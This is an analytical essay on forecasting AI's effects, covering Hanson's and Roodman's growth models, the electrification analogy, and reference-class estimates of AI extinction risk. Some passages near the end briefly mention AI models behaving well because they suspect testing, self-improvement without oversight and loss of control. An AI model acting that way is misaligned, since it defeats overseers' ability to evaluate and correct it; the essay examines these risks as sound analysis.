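The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) divides two million years of economic history into three "growth modes". Within each mode, output doubles in a fixed time until a much faster-growing kind of economy takes over. Hanson's figures came mostly from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who had derived them from estimates of population.

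| Growth mode | Years for output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 | AD 2020 |

Each growth mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If another transition brought a similar jump, output would double every one to three weeks. Hanson also estimated when this might happen by assuming the industrial mode would last through as much growth as earlier ones. He got six possible dates between 1976 and 2120, two of which had already passed.

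He made the forecast conditional on a faster mode being possible, and he expected physical limits to stop such growth within a few decades. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he restated the forecast, saying that within a century or so the economy would start to double every month or faster.

Hanson's forecast that the economy will start doubling every few weeks is fragile. He calculated it from a 6.3-year doubling time for industry, which the world economy has never reached. The economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and his preferred model treats the move from farming to industry as still under way. A second model, which fitted the data almost as well, put the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. When Hanson gave both models only the data up to 1900, the second predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual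 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold, because it put the transition to industry forty years too late.

### Growth that feeds on itself

David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, fitted a single accelerating curve instead. The idea behind it is a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. The growth rate should therefore rise as the economy gets bigger. If *P* is gross world product, *t* is time, and *a* and *b* are positive constants, then

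dP/dt = aP^(1+b).

Dividing both sides by *P* gives the growth rate, aP^b. If *b* were zero, the growth rate would be constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. With *b* above zero, the rate rises with *P*. To solve the equation, put everything that involves *P* on one side:

P^(−1−b) dP = a dt.

Integrating gives P^(−b) = ab(T − t), where *T* is a constant that depends on the size of the economy at the start. Therefore

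P = [ab(T − t)]^(−1/b).

As the date *t* approaches *T*, the bracket shrinks to zero, and because the exponent is negative, *P* becomes infinite at *T*. With *b* at 0.55, each doubling takes 68 percent as long as the one before. If the next takes 10 years, the following ones take 6.8, 4.7 and 3.2 years, so an endless series of doublings fits into less than 32 years.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this kind of curve to world population and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. They seem to have picked the exact day as a joke. The date passed last month, but population growth had peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then fallen by half.

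In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention could shift all later history. He fitted it to estimates of world product since 10,000 BC. His preferred value of *b* was 0.55, and the model's median date for infinite output was 2047. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson reports that the model gives a 50 percent chance of growth reaching 30 percent a year by 2043.

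In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his plainer account of the work, Roodman treats the curve as a sign of direction. He does not think output will become infinite, since that would break the laws of physics. If the long pattern continues, he expects some kind of economic explosion, most plausibly through AI. But when he added natural resources that growth depletes to the model, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He concluded that the human economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

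He also reported where the model fails. For each date, he fitted it to the earlier data and simulated what came next. Actual output was in the 95th percentile of the simulated paths in 1820, surprisingly high again in 1870 and 1913, and surprisingly low since 1990. The model did much worse with output per person, where the median simulated history had already exploded by 6600 BC.

Davidson attributes the recent steadiness of growth to people having fewer children as they got richer, which broke the link between higher output and more people. AI could restore a similar link, because a growing economy could build more machines to do the work of researchers. The argument therefore relies on a proposed mechanism as well as on extrapolation. Whether that mechanism would work depends much more on what AI can do than on the size of the population in 5000 BC.

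### How good are the ancient figures?

The extrapolation itself depends on estimates of ancient population. An influential 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer used population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, which Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, traced to "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. Estimates of early output require further guesswork. DeLong calculated income per person from population growth by assuming a simple relation between the two. Roodman's series starts with 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. Some of the smoothness of the long curve may therefore come from the methods used to estimate it.

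A modest error in one population estimate can remove the acceleration from a large part of the record. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates many researchers use, put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. By those figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years afterward, so growth sped up. But if the true population in AD 1 was 50% larger, the doubling times were about 1,670 and 2,040 years, so growth slowed.

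Roodman tested the effect of bad data by raising all his early figures, then lowering them, by as much as a factor of 2.7 for the oldest. The median projected date stayed between 2043 and 2050. However, he moved all the figures in the same direction each time, so we can learn little from the test about the effect of an error at a single date, which would make growth look too slow on one side of that date and too fast on the other.

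Garfinkel concluded that growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single transition fits the data at least as well. He mainly targeted Kremer's version of the theory, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy (*b* = 1). Evidence against that version does not necessarily count against Roodman's estimate of 0.55, which also leads to infinite output, but with gentler acceleration.

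Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on Garfinkel's post. He accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too poor to use. But growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, where the data are best, and he thought a continuous curve fitted that period much better than a series of separate exponential modes. He also objected that Hanson's preferred model should be expected to fit better than Roodman's because it has eight adjustable numbers and Roodman's has four. Holden Karnofsky, who had used the accelerating curve in his writing about AI, still called it a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" in *A note on historical economic growth*.

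Christiano is right that discarding bad data doesn't favor jumps over a smooth curve. Discarding that data leaves forecasters with about five centuries of usable figures, which contain one big acceleration. A history of separate jumps need not be reassuring, since Hanson's model consists of jumps and gives the most extreme forecast.

Later research has mostly made the extrapolation look weaker. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital, rises by a roughly fixed amount each year, not by a fixed percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 every year, its growth rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent by the time it reaches 200. The yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, which looks more like separate jumps than steady acceleration. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones,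 López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods, but it does not rule out another jump.

*Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (Clancy, 2026) tests a simpler argument that needs no ancient data. Britain's growth per person rose about fifteenfold, from 0.07 percent a year between 1252 and 1652 to 1.02 percent between 1850 and 1913. People who expect explosive growth argue that this would have sounded incredible beforehand, so we shouldn't dismiss a tenfold acceleration today. Clancy answers that preindustrial output varied so much that years with ten times the average growth were fairly common, while today they are much rarer. An acceleration equally large relative to normal variation would now raise growth in the richest economies to only about 2.8 percent a year.

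His first point is a good reply to the argument about incredulity. The 2.8 percent is less convincing as a forecast, because a good harvest raises output for one year, whereas annual growth of 1.02 percent nearly triples it over a century. It isn't obvious why the size of ordinary fluctuations should limit a lasting change. Still, Clancy is right that a large multiple of a tiny growth rate can be small. Rinehart (2026) notes in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* that Britain's total output grew by 2.3 percent a year in its strongest period, about as fast as American output since 2000.

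### Waiting for the dynamo

The slow forecast relies mainly on how factories adopted electricity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Three years later the economic historian Paul David suggested a reason by comparing the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article about David's paper, repeats his figures. In 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only 3 percent of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power.

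David blamed much of the delay on the design of existing factories. One steam engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so owners packed the machines around it, often on several floors. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in cheaper single-story buildings. But this layout required new factories, and few owners wanted to scrap old ones that still ran. Manufacturing productivity took off only in the 1920s.

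The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and people deciding to use them. Each step has its own speed limit, so a model can improve in months while a hospital takes years to change how it works. They draw heavily on electrification and expect AI's economic effects to take decades. They describe this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

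The famous forty years depend on when one starts counting. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* counts from the 1870s and gets nearly half a century. His work supplies both the data for Hanson's fast forecast and a version of the story behind the slow one. For AI, forty years counted from ChatGPT would end in 2062, but forty years counted from the first AI programs of the 1950s ended in the 1990s.

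American factory owners also had reasons other than electricity to use labor more efficiently after the First World War, because immigration fell, wages rose and managers reorganized work. The economic historian Alexander Field has argued that the most technologically progressive years of the twentieth century came in the 1930s, with much of the progress outside manufacturing. If he is right, the gains were spread over more years and industries than the story of factory motors suggests.

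As a mechanism case, the dynamo fits some uses of AI better than others. A company can start using a language model over the internet without constructing a new building. AI can also help with the reorganization it requires, for example by rewriting old software, whereas dynamos could not help redesign factories. But people still have to decide who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes, and doctors or judges may take years to trust it.

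In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) rely much less on history. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Readers can check this against how trials work today, so the argument would hold even if historians rejected the dynamo story. It also allows for the pace to change, since they want regulators to find ways to make trials faster.

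In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) raises a more general objection to arguing from history, which is that people facing uncertainty tend to pick past events with comforting endings. His examples are mostly political, such as the Cold War, but the objection also applies to electrification, because everyone who hears the dynamo story already knows that electricity made people richer and did not cause human extinction.

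### The forecasts against recent data

World output is growing by about 3 percent a year. In the simple version of Roodman's equation, the growth rate at date *t* is 1/[*b*(*T* − *t*)], where *T* is the date of the predicted explosion in output. With *b* at 0.55 and *T* at 2047, growth should be about 9 percent in 2026, three times the actual rate. Since 1990, world output has been lower than the full model predicts, which is harder to attribute to chance than a bad year or two. Refitting the model would move the explosion to a later date, so slow growth weakens the forecast but never quite refutes it.

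The available figures show no boom in American productivity either. Frey (2026) reports in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. A productivity measure that adjusts for how intensively workers and machines are used rose by only 0.2 percent over the year. During the computer boom around 2000, productivity grew by about 3 percent a year. These numbers fit the slow forecast, but the latest are a year old, and quarterly productivity figures are noisy.

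People have taken up AI much faster than they took up electric light, though the comparison is rather unfair because homes had to be wired for electricity first. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its launch. Businesses were slower, and in mid-2025 only about 9 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that difference, because trying a chatbot doesn't require anyone to reorganize a company.

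So far, the slow forecast has been more accurate about productivity. The fast one was more accurate about the technology, since Roodman named AI as the most likely source of an explosion more than two years before ChatGPT, and AI's abilities have since improved faster than most forecasters expected. The two sides mostly agree about the next few years. Kapoor wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) with several others, including people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. They agreed that AI might still fail at some routine tasks in 2029, and that its economic effect would be at least comparable to the internet's.

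Even AI companies' published scenarios mostly have slower growth than the long-run curves. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), an essay from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, cites three Anthropic scenarios, with growth of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent a year. The last, which Anthropic calls "extreme", would double output in about five years, but its growth rate is only about half of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

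Steady economic growth today is weak evidence against a later explosion, because a fast transition could have little effect on total growth at first. Suppose fully automated businesses make up 0.1 percent of the economy and double their output every year. They add 0.1 percentage points to growth this year, about 3 points after five years and about 10 after seven. Christiano made a similar calculation in his reply to Garfinkel. The assumption that the doubling continues is doubtful. Hanson himself observes that fast-growing parts of an economy almost always slow down as they run into the limits of the rest.

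Whether AI could escape those limits depends largely on what it does for research. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether generative AI is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until most people had one. The dynamo led to further inventions in many industries, and the microscope helped scientists make discoveries. For growth to feed on itself, AI would have to go beyond helping scientists and make most of the discoveries.

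AI would have to do most of the work of research to speed it up greatly. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only a third faster. If AI did 90 percent, research would go ten times as fast. Kapoor and colleagues report rapid progress on research tasks whose results are easy to check, and much less on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written on their own. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models.

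## Which past events should AI be compared with?

Forecasters who expect AI to transform the economy quickly compare it with the start of farming and industry, and those who expect slow change compare it with the electric motor. AI has something in common with both, so better data on ancient populations or old factories would not show which comparison is right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes, an outcome can have a different frequency in each, and the event doesn't determine which class to use.

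Car insurance is a simple example. Suppose that each year 5 percent of drivers in a city have an accident, as do 9 percent of drivers under 25 and 3 percent of people with small cars. A 22-year-old in the city who drives a small car belongs to all three classes. An insurer could look only at young local drivers of small cars, but there are fewer of them, so chance affects their accident rate more. Matching the driver on more details would shrink the class further, until it contained nobody else.

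In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability that can guide people's beliefs, including the view that probabilities are only degrees of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) calls it the real obstacle to inferring a probability for one case. Insurers can tolerate the problem because they make many predictions and can check them every year. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can keep it small across many predictions but can't solve it for a single one. Human extinction caused by AI would be a single case, and nobody could check the forecast afterward.

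### Reference class tennis

In 2005, people were already arguing about whether AI has a reference class. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, said on a mailing list about future technology that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. He thought the method needed past cases that were almost like repeated rolls of the same die. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that looser comparisons could still be useful. He suggested, for example, taking the events that somebody had predicted and called unlike anything before, and finding out how many of them happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky answered there that the right class has to be obvious from the start, and that a forecaster who needs to invent one is no longer taking the outside view.

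Hanson's class is clever because calling AI unprecedented puts it in the class. But the class would mix predictions of nuclear weapons with predictions of the Second Coming, and its base rate would depend mostly on how many religious prophecies the researcher included.

Yudkowsky later used the name "reference class tennis" for debates in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. He accepts that the outside view works very well for questions such as how long someone's Christmas shopping will take. He says it works when a forecaster has a dozen past examples and the new case differs from them no more than they differ from one another. But for a forecast twenty years ahead, he argues, there may be a hundred possible classes, and choosing one amounts to assuming the answer. A critic replied that the method had done well on some long-range questions. People had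 repeatedly expected shortages of coal, food or oil to end economic growth, while anyone who looked at other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have correctly expected growth to continue. Yudkowsky suspected that the critic had picked those examples because past trends had continued in them, and asked what the method would have predicted about nuclear weapons or the moon landing.

His rule about differences is good at exposing weak comparisons. If a forecaster picks five revolutions that all failed and adds AI as a sixth case, AI plainly differs from the five more than they differ from one another. But a very mixed class passes the test easily. A spoon and a hydrogen bomb are both inventions, and AI is arguably no further from either than they are from each other, yet the death rate from all inventions isn't a good estimate of the death rate from AI.

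*“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, a post by Yudkowsky, objects to people who use the phrase to end an argument. In 2021 Kokotajlo went further and proposed that people stop using the term. He had seen it applied to many methods, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and feeling that an idea sounded too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. Studies had found that counting similar cases improves some forecasts, and he thought people trusted the other methods more because they shared the name. He wanted people to name the method they were using. Yudkowsky worried that they would start calling everything "reference class forecasting" instead. That could still be an improvement, since others could then ask which class they meant.

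### Six classes for an AI catastrophe

Freitas-Groff collected six classes and compared their results instead of defending one. He wanted to estimate the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction, and the share of humanity's resources it would come to control. One class was governments and corporations, which he treated as more intelligent than any individual and used only for the resource estimate. The other five classes gave these average chances of extinction within fifty years.

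| Class | What he counted | Average chance |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Other species that died out | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Human extinctions so far, which is none | 3.9% |
| Defective products | Recalls and withdrawals of cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Deaths in recorded incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | Published estimates for asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and others | 0.005% |

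The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest, and the entries within a class can differ almost as much. In the species class, the base rate is 50 percent if humans are the only relevant case, because half of all megafauna species (very large animals, such as mammoths) died out after humans spread around the world. Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by other great apes, which are also intelligent, so averaging over the eight living great ape species, humans included, lowers the rate to 6.25 percent. Averaging over about 450 primate species lowers it to 0.11 percent.

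Some scientists also dispute the history, blaming a changing climate for much of the loss of megafauna. If they are right about half of the loss, the rate for humans would fall from 50 to 25 percent. That is a large revision by historical standards, but it matters far less than the decision to count chimpanzees and lemurs.

A reader suggested a closer comparison, the other human species that were alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared. Freitas-Groff thought that modern humans might have wiped out one of these roughly eighteen species, the Neanderthals. He left this comparison out because the evidence was too unclear, although one in eighteen is close to his average for species in general.

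Freitas-Groff also had to decide how to convert the speed of past extinctions into the speed of an AI. The megafauna disappeared over tens of thousands of years, so an AI that worked at the same pace would probably kill nobody in its first fifty years. He therefore also measured time in computations, using estimates of how many calculations human brains had performed before the extinctions and how soon computers could match them. On that measure, fifty years is more than enough time for an AI to cause an extinction. He gave weight to both answers, but paleontology can't show which one is right.

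To combine the classes, he started from equal weights, reduced the weight of estimates that largely repeated one another, and then adjusted for how informative he found each class. He gave the most weight to the species class, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the rest. His overall range for extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03 to 4 percent. But his tables cover the fifty years after superhuman AI arrives, so they fit 2070 only if it had arrived at about the time he was writing.

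Most of the gap between 0.03 and 4 percent comes from using two kinds of average. The arithmetic mean of 10 percent and 0.001 percent is about 5 percent. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root, is 0.1 percent. Freitas-Groff used a version of the geometric mean based on odds, which gives nearly the same result for small probabilities. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the classes with the highest estimates, while a single tiny estimate can greatly lower the geometric mean.

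His estimates for control of resources are much higher. He expected superhuman AI to control between 5 and 60 percent of what humans control now, with averages of 16 to 26 percent. He was also counting work that people might choose to hand over, so this need not mean a takeover against their will.

### How many inventions looked deadly?

Threatening inventions seem the most natural comparison class for AI, and they show how a judgment about what to count can determine the answer. No invention has caused human extinction, so a simple frequency would be zero however many inventions were on the list. Few people would accept that a new technology carries no risk.

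Freitas-Groff avoided this by starting from a prior, an estimate made before counting any cases. The one he chose, called Beta(0.5, 0.5), works as if half an extinction and half a survival had already happened. After *n* inventions and *k* extinctions, the estimated chance that the next invention causes extinction is

(*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1).

Since *k* is zero, this becomes 0.5/(*n* + 1). With 7 inventions it is 0.5/8, or 6.25 percent. With 81 it is 0.5/82, or 0.61 percent.

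To find *n*, he went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those he could imagine leading to something like extinction. He then counted them in three ways. The counts below follow from his formula and results.

| Method of counting | Inventions | Estimated chance | Rate that would leave a 1% chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every threatening invention | 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |
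| Distinct categories of threatening invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Share of today's emerging technologies with plausible claims of extinction risk, applied to past inventions | About 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

The estimate changes tenfold depending on choices such as whether several kinds of explosive count as one invention or many. Historians who agree on every date in the timeline could still disagree about how to count inventions, because the count depends on what would have seemed threatening to people at the time.

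The right-hand column shows that a short record can rule out only high rates of extinction. If every threatening invention had a 40 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving nine of them would be 0.6⁹, or about 1 percent, so surviving nine is strong evidence only against rates of 40 percent or more. The estimates also depend on the prior. A common alternative starts from one whole extinction and one whole survival, which gives 1/(*n* + 2) and nearly doubles the estimates, to 11.1 percent for 7 inventions and 1.2 percent for 81. Freitas-Groff treats his figures for this class as upper bounds because they start from even odds and ignore everything else people know about the risk.

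### Cases that ended otherwise

A comparison class must also include cases that turned out differently from the ones that drew attention to it, because choosing cases by their outcome can make a harmless feature look like a cause. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that historians study 100 ancient societies, of which 20 collapsed. To test whether stagnant societies are prone to collapse, they also record whether each society was inventing much.

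| | Collapsed | Survived | Share that collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnant | 18 | 72 | 20% |
| Inventive | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Share that were stagnant | 90% | 90% | |

Stagnation was just as common among the survivors as among the 20 societies that collapsed, so stagnant societies were no more likely to collapse than inventive ones. A writer who looked only at the collapses would find stagnation in 18 of them and might blame it. It is plausible that stagnation was equally common in both groups, because almost every ancient society would look stagnant by modern standards.

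In this example, the historians can fix the mistake by adding the 80 survivors. A count of human extinctions is also missing cases, like the lists of fallen states. Nobody can add them, because anyone alive to make the count will find zero extinctions, whatever the true rate was. Freitas-Groff raises this problem for natural risks, such as asteroids, which people have had to survive for a very long time. He thinks it matters much less for recent dangers such as nuclear war and engineered diseases.

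Nobody would be left to record an invention that killed everyone, but looking at smaller disasters partly avoids this problem. An invention that killed a third of humanity would have left plenty of people to write about it, and no invention on anyone's list has killed that many. This is some evidence that such inventions rarely come close to being deadly enough to kill everyone. It would be much weaker evidence about a technology that tended either to do little harm or to kill everyone, which is roughly what some people fear from a superintelligence.

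### Past false alarms

Many people dismiss worries about AI by pointing to technologies that people once feared for no good reason. The investor Sarah Guo has said that people once expected trains, electricity and much else to end the world. Some Victorian doctors did think that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, but that isn't a prediction of human extinction, and there is no sign that serious experts ever made such a prediction about trains. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, went to court in Hawaii because they feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly disagreed, whereas many leading AI researchers share the worry about AI.

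In 2024 the writer Scott Alexander tried to work out why anyone is convinced by arguments that rest on a single past event. His example was a claim that people had once feared coffee, so fears about AI would also come to nothing. One false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, which everybody already knew, and someone could just as easily name a warning that came true. Alexander then noticed that people on his own side, who worry about AI risk, argued in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than a day before Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That story shows that experts can be wrong about what is possible, but not how often they are wrong.

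Alexander also considered whether the coffee story could be one small piece of evidence among many. He concluded that this depends on how the speaker found it. A case drawn at random from all past alarms would be slightly informative, but one that someone went looking for is almost no evidence, because anyone who searches long enough will find one.

Even the coffee story may not be a false alarm, because the warning was reasonable from a king's point of view. Rulers worried less about the drink than about the coffeehouses, where people met to discuss politics. Charles II of England tried to close them in 1675 because he thought customers were spreading sedition. A little over a century later, revolutionaries in Paris did meet and make speeches in cafés.

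The Year 2000 bug is another disputed case. Programmers had stored years as two digits and feared that computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. Very little went wrong. People who cite this as a false alarm leave out the years programmers spent fixing the software. But countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. Those countries may have benefited from repairs that software companies made elsewhere. A forecaster could count the bug as a false alarm or as a real danger that people averted, and these readings have opposite implications for spending on AI safety.

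To calculate a usable base rate, researchers would choose a list of past warnings without regard to how they turned out, then find what share came true. The list would include public health experts' warnings in the 1920s about leaded gasoline, which companies went on selling for decades, and many failed predictions of famine. But it would include few warnings of extinction from leading experts in the technology concerned, and none that had come true, because nobody would have survived to compile the list.

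### One technology in three classes

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) places AI in three classes at once. Each class highlights a different feature of AI and supports different policies.

| AI compared with | Shared feature | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Some failures could be catastrophic and irreversible | Independent audits, tracking of computing power, export controls |
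| The Industrial Revolution | Machines take over tasks throughout the economy | Retraining, wage insurance, competition policy, open standards |
| Fifty years of computing | Costs fall and use spreads widely, while a few companies dominate production | Expect persistent open-source competition and greater risks to privacy |

Makrehchi considers the three views complementary, and for most purposes they are. A government can audit powerful models and pay for retraining at the same time. But the views conflict on whether companies should publish their models for anyone to download. In the computing comparison, open-source developers are a healthy counterweight to a few dominant firms, while in the nuclear comparison, publishing a model resembles giving away a weapon design. Makrehchi lists how cheaply released models spread among the dangers. Agreeing that AI belongs to all three classes doesn't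 give a legislator voting on open models a reason to rely on one comparison over the other.

The paper also reviews seven major changes: writing, printing, the Black Death, the exchange of plants, animals and diseases after Columbus, industrialization, nuclear weapons and the internet. It concludes that history has no true singularity (a break after which the old rules no longer apply), because institutions eventually absorbed each change. This reasoning again selects on the outcome, because it counts a change as governable if anyone's institutions survived it. The states and markets that absorbed the exchange after Columbus were mostly European, and the Aztec and Inca empires did not survive.

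More usefully, Makrehchi suggests five tests of whether AI is continuing an old pattern or breaking with it.

| Test | Sign that AI fits past patterns | Sign of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Simple trends keep predicting how well models perform | The trends fail abruptly in many areas |
| Self-improvement | People direct the improvement of AI systems | Systems substantially improve themselves without human oversight |
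| Governance | Audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data still limit progress | Those limits disappear |
| Adaptation | Schools, laws and labor markets adjust within years | Change overwhelms them within months |

These tests shift the argument from resemblance to things people can observe, but they still leave room for dispute. For example, if AI did most of a laboratory's research while people supervised it, the second test would give no clear answer. The first test is also a doubtful sign of safety, because a trend can stay smooth up to the point where the systems become dangerous.

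### Is AI too different to compare?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that no class of past events is good enough for estimating the risk of extinction from AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* ranks forecasts by difficulty, starting with coin tosses. Car accidents come next, and using different data might change an estimate of their risk by 20 percent. Political events are harder. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock argued that a Greek exit could still belong to several classes, such as failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction by AI far harder to forecast than any of these. They say we can learn nothing from animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution or deadly accidents about whether people will build a superintelligent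 system or lose control of one.

They contrast AI with asteroids. No asteroid has wiped out humanity either, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency and damage, so they can estimate the chance of a very large one. Freitas-Groff's results for AI incidents suggest that the same method fails for AI. He had at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed people, and he fitted several standard curves to the number of deaths. The estimated chance of 8 billion deaths within fifty years ranged from zero to 0.1 percent, depending on the curve. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit to the data.

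Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they can do, and a forecaster's intuition about which class of events to use is a weak explanation. But they describe the difference between AI and other events as "a matter of degree, not kind". If so, past cases should gradually lose weight as they become less similar to AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in claiming that such cases reveal nothing. They do think history can offer qualitative insights, which fits their own use of electricity as a precedent for slow adoption, since they attached no probabilities to it.

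Barnett objects to single comparisons. In *Against most AI risk analogies*, he lists writers who have likened AI to an alien species, an octopus, an engineered virus and a summoned spirit. He also cites the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who repeated a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He says such comparisons can show that an outcome is possible but not that it is plausible, and that people tend to choose the one that suits their conclusion. He prefers detailed arguments about how AI systems work.

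Barnett then predicts that people will shape AI systems to fill roles in human society, which he calls a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". A commenter objected that this also depends on a comparison, because somebody has to decide which trends to extend and whether to extend them in a straight line. Barnett himself used history in the dispute over Cortés, where he cited African states that had held out against Europeans for centuries. But he was testing whether disease explained the Spanish victories, which is a better use of a past case than using it to evoke a picture.

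In *But AI is Different*, AgentMa (2026) thinks people exempt AI from history too readily. When skeptics bring up a precedent, believers answer that a superintelligence would be too powerful for it to apply. For instance, a skeptic might say that rulers have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, and a believer might reply that slaves had human goals and limited power. AgentMa calls this "reference-class escape" and considers the premise self-sealing, because anyone who holds it can dismiss any evidence about the past or about present systems. A commenter on *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* recalls a similar claim from the dotcom boom, when people said that the old economic rules no longer applied.

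One reader replied to AgentMa that the failure of electricity, television and phones to automate all mental work is poor evidence about AI, which has a much clearer way of doing so. This is a reasonable reply, because a difference justifies rejecting a precedent when it affects the cause of the outcome. For example, rulers kept control of coerced populations partly because they were better armed and better organized, and an AI system that could plan better than its owners would remove part of that advantage. But people who believe AI is dangerous also have to say what evidence would count against their view, such as continued success at controlling AI systems that outperform their supervisors. Otherwise they can be accused of holding a view that no evidence could change.

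Freitas-Groff thinks reference classes are useful even though there are many of them, because some are more plausible than others and the spread of results suggests a reasonable range. The second claim is hard to accept, since one person chose both the classes and the weights, and the range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His better argument is that the exercise shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. In his results, comparing AI mainly with what humans did to other animals gives a worrying number, while comparing it mainly with earlier extinction threats does not. Two people who discover that this is why they disagree can discuss whether an AI would be more like a new species or an asteroid, instead of repeating their overall estimates.

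### What could settle the choice

Asking whether the feature that defines a class affects the outcome can help settle some disputes over classes. For thousands of years, people bred dogs, but not chimpanzees, to be safe around humans. Developers also select AI models for good behavior, which supports comparing AI with dogs. But breeders had many generations to notice which dogs bit people, and dogs didn't behave well because they suspected they were being tested. Researchers can investigate whether AI models do that, but comparing the models with pets won't show it.

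A class should also have a membership rule that other people can apply. If two historians separately applied the rule to the same timeline and one found 81 threatening inventions while the other found 9, the rule would be too vague to support a base rate. It is best to write the rule down before looking at how the cases ended. Kokotajlo has suggested judging a class by how hard it is to dispute. Dispute is a sensible warning sign, though people can also agree on a class out of habit.

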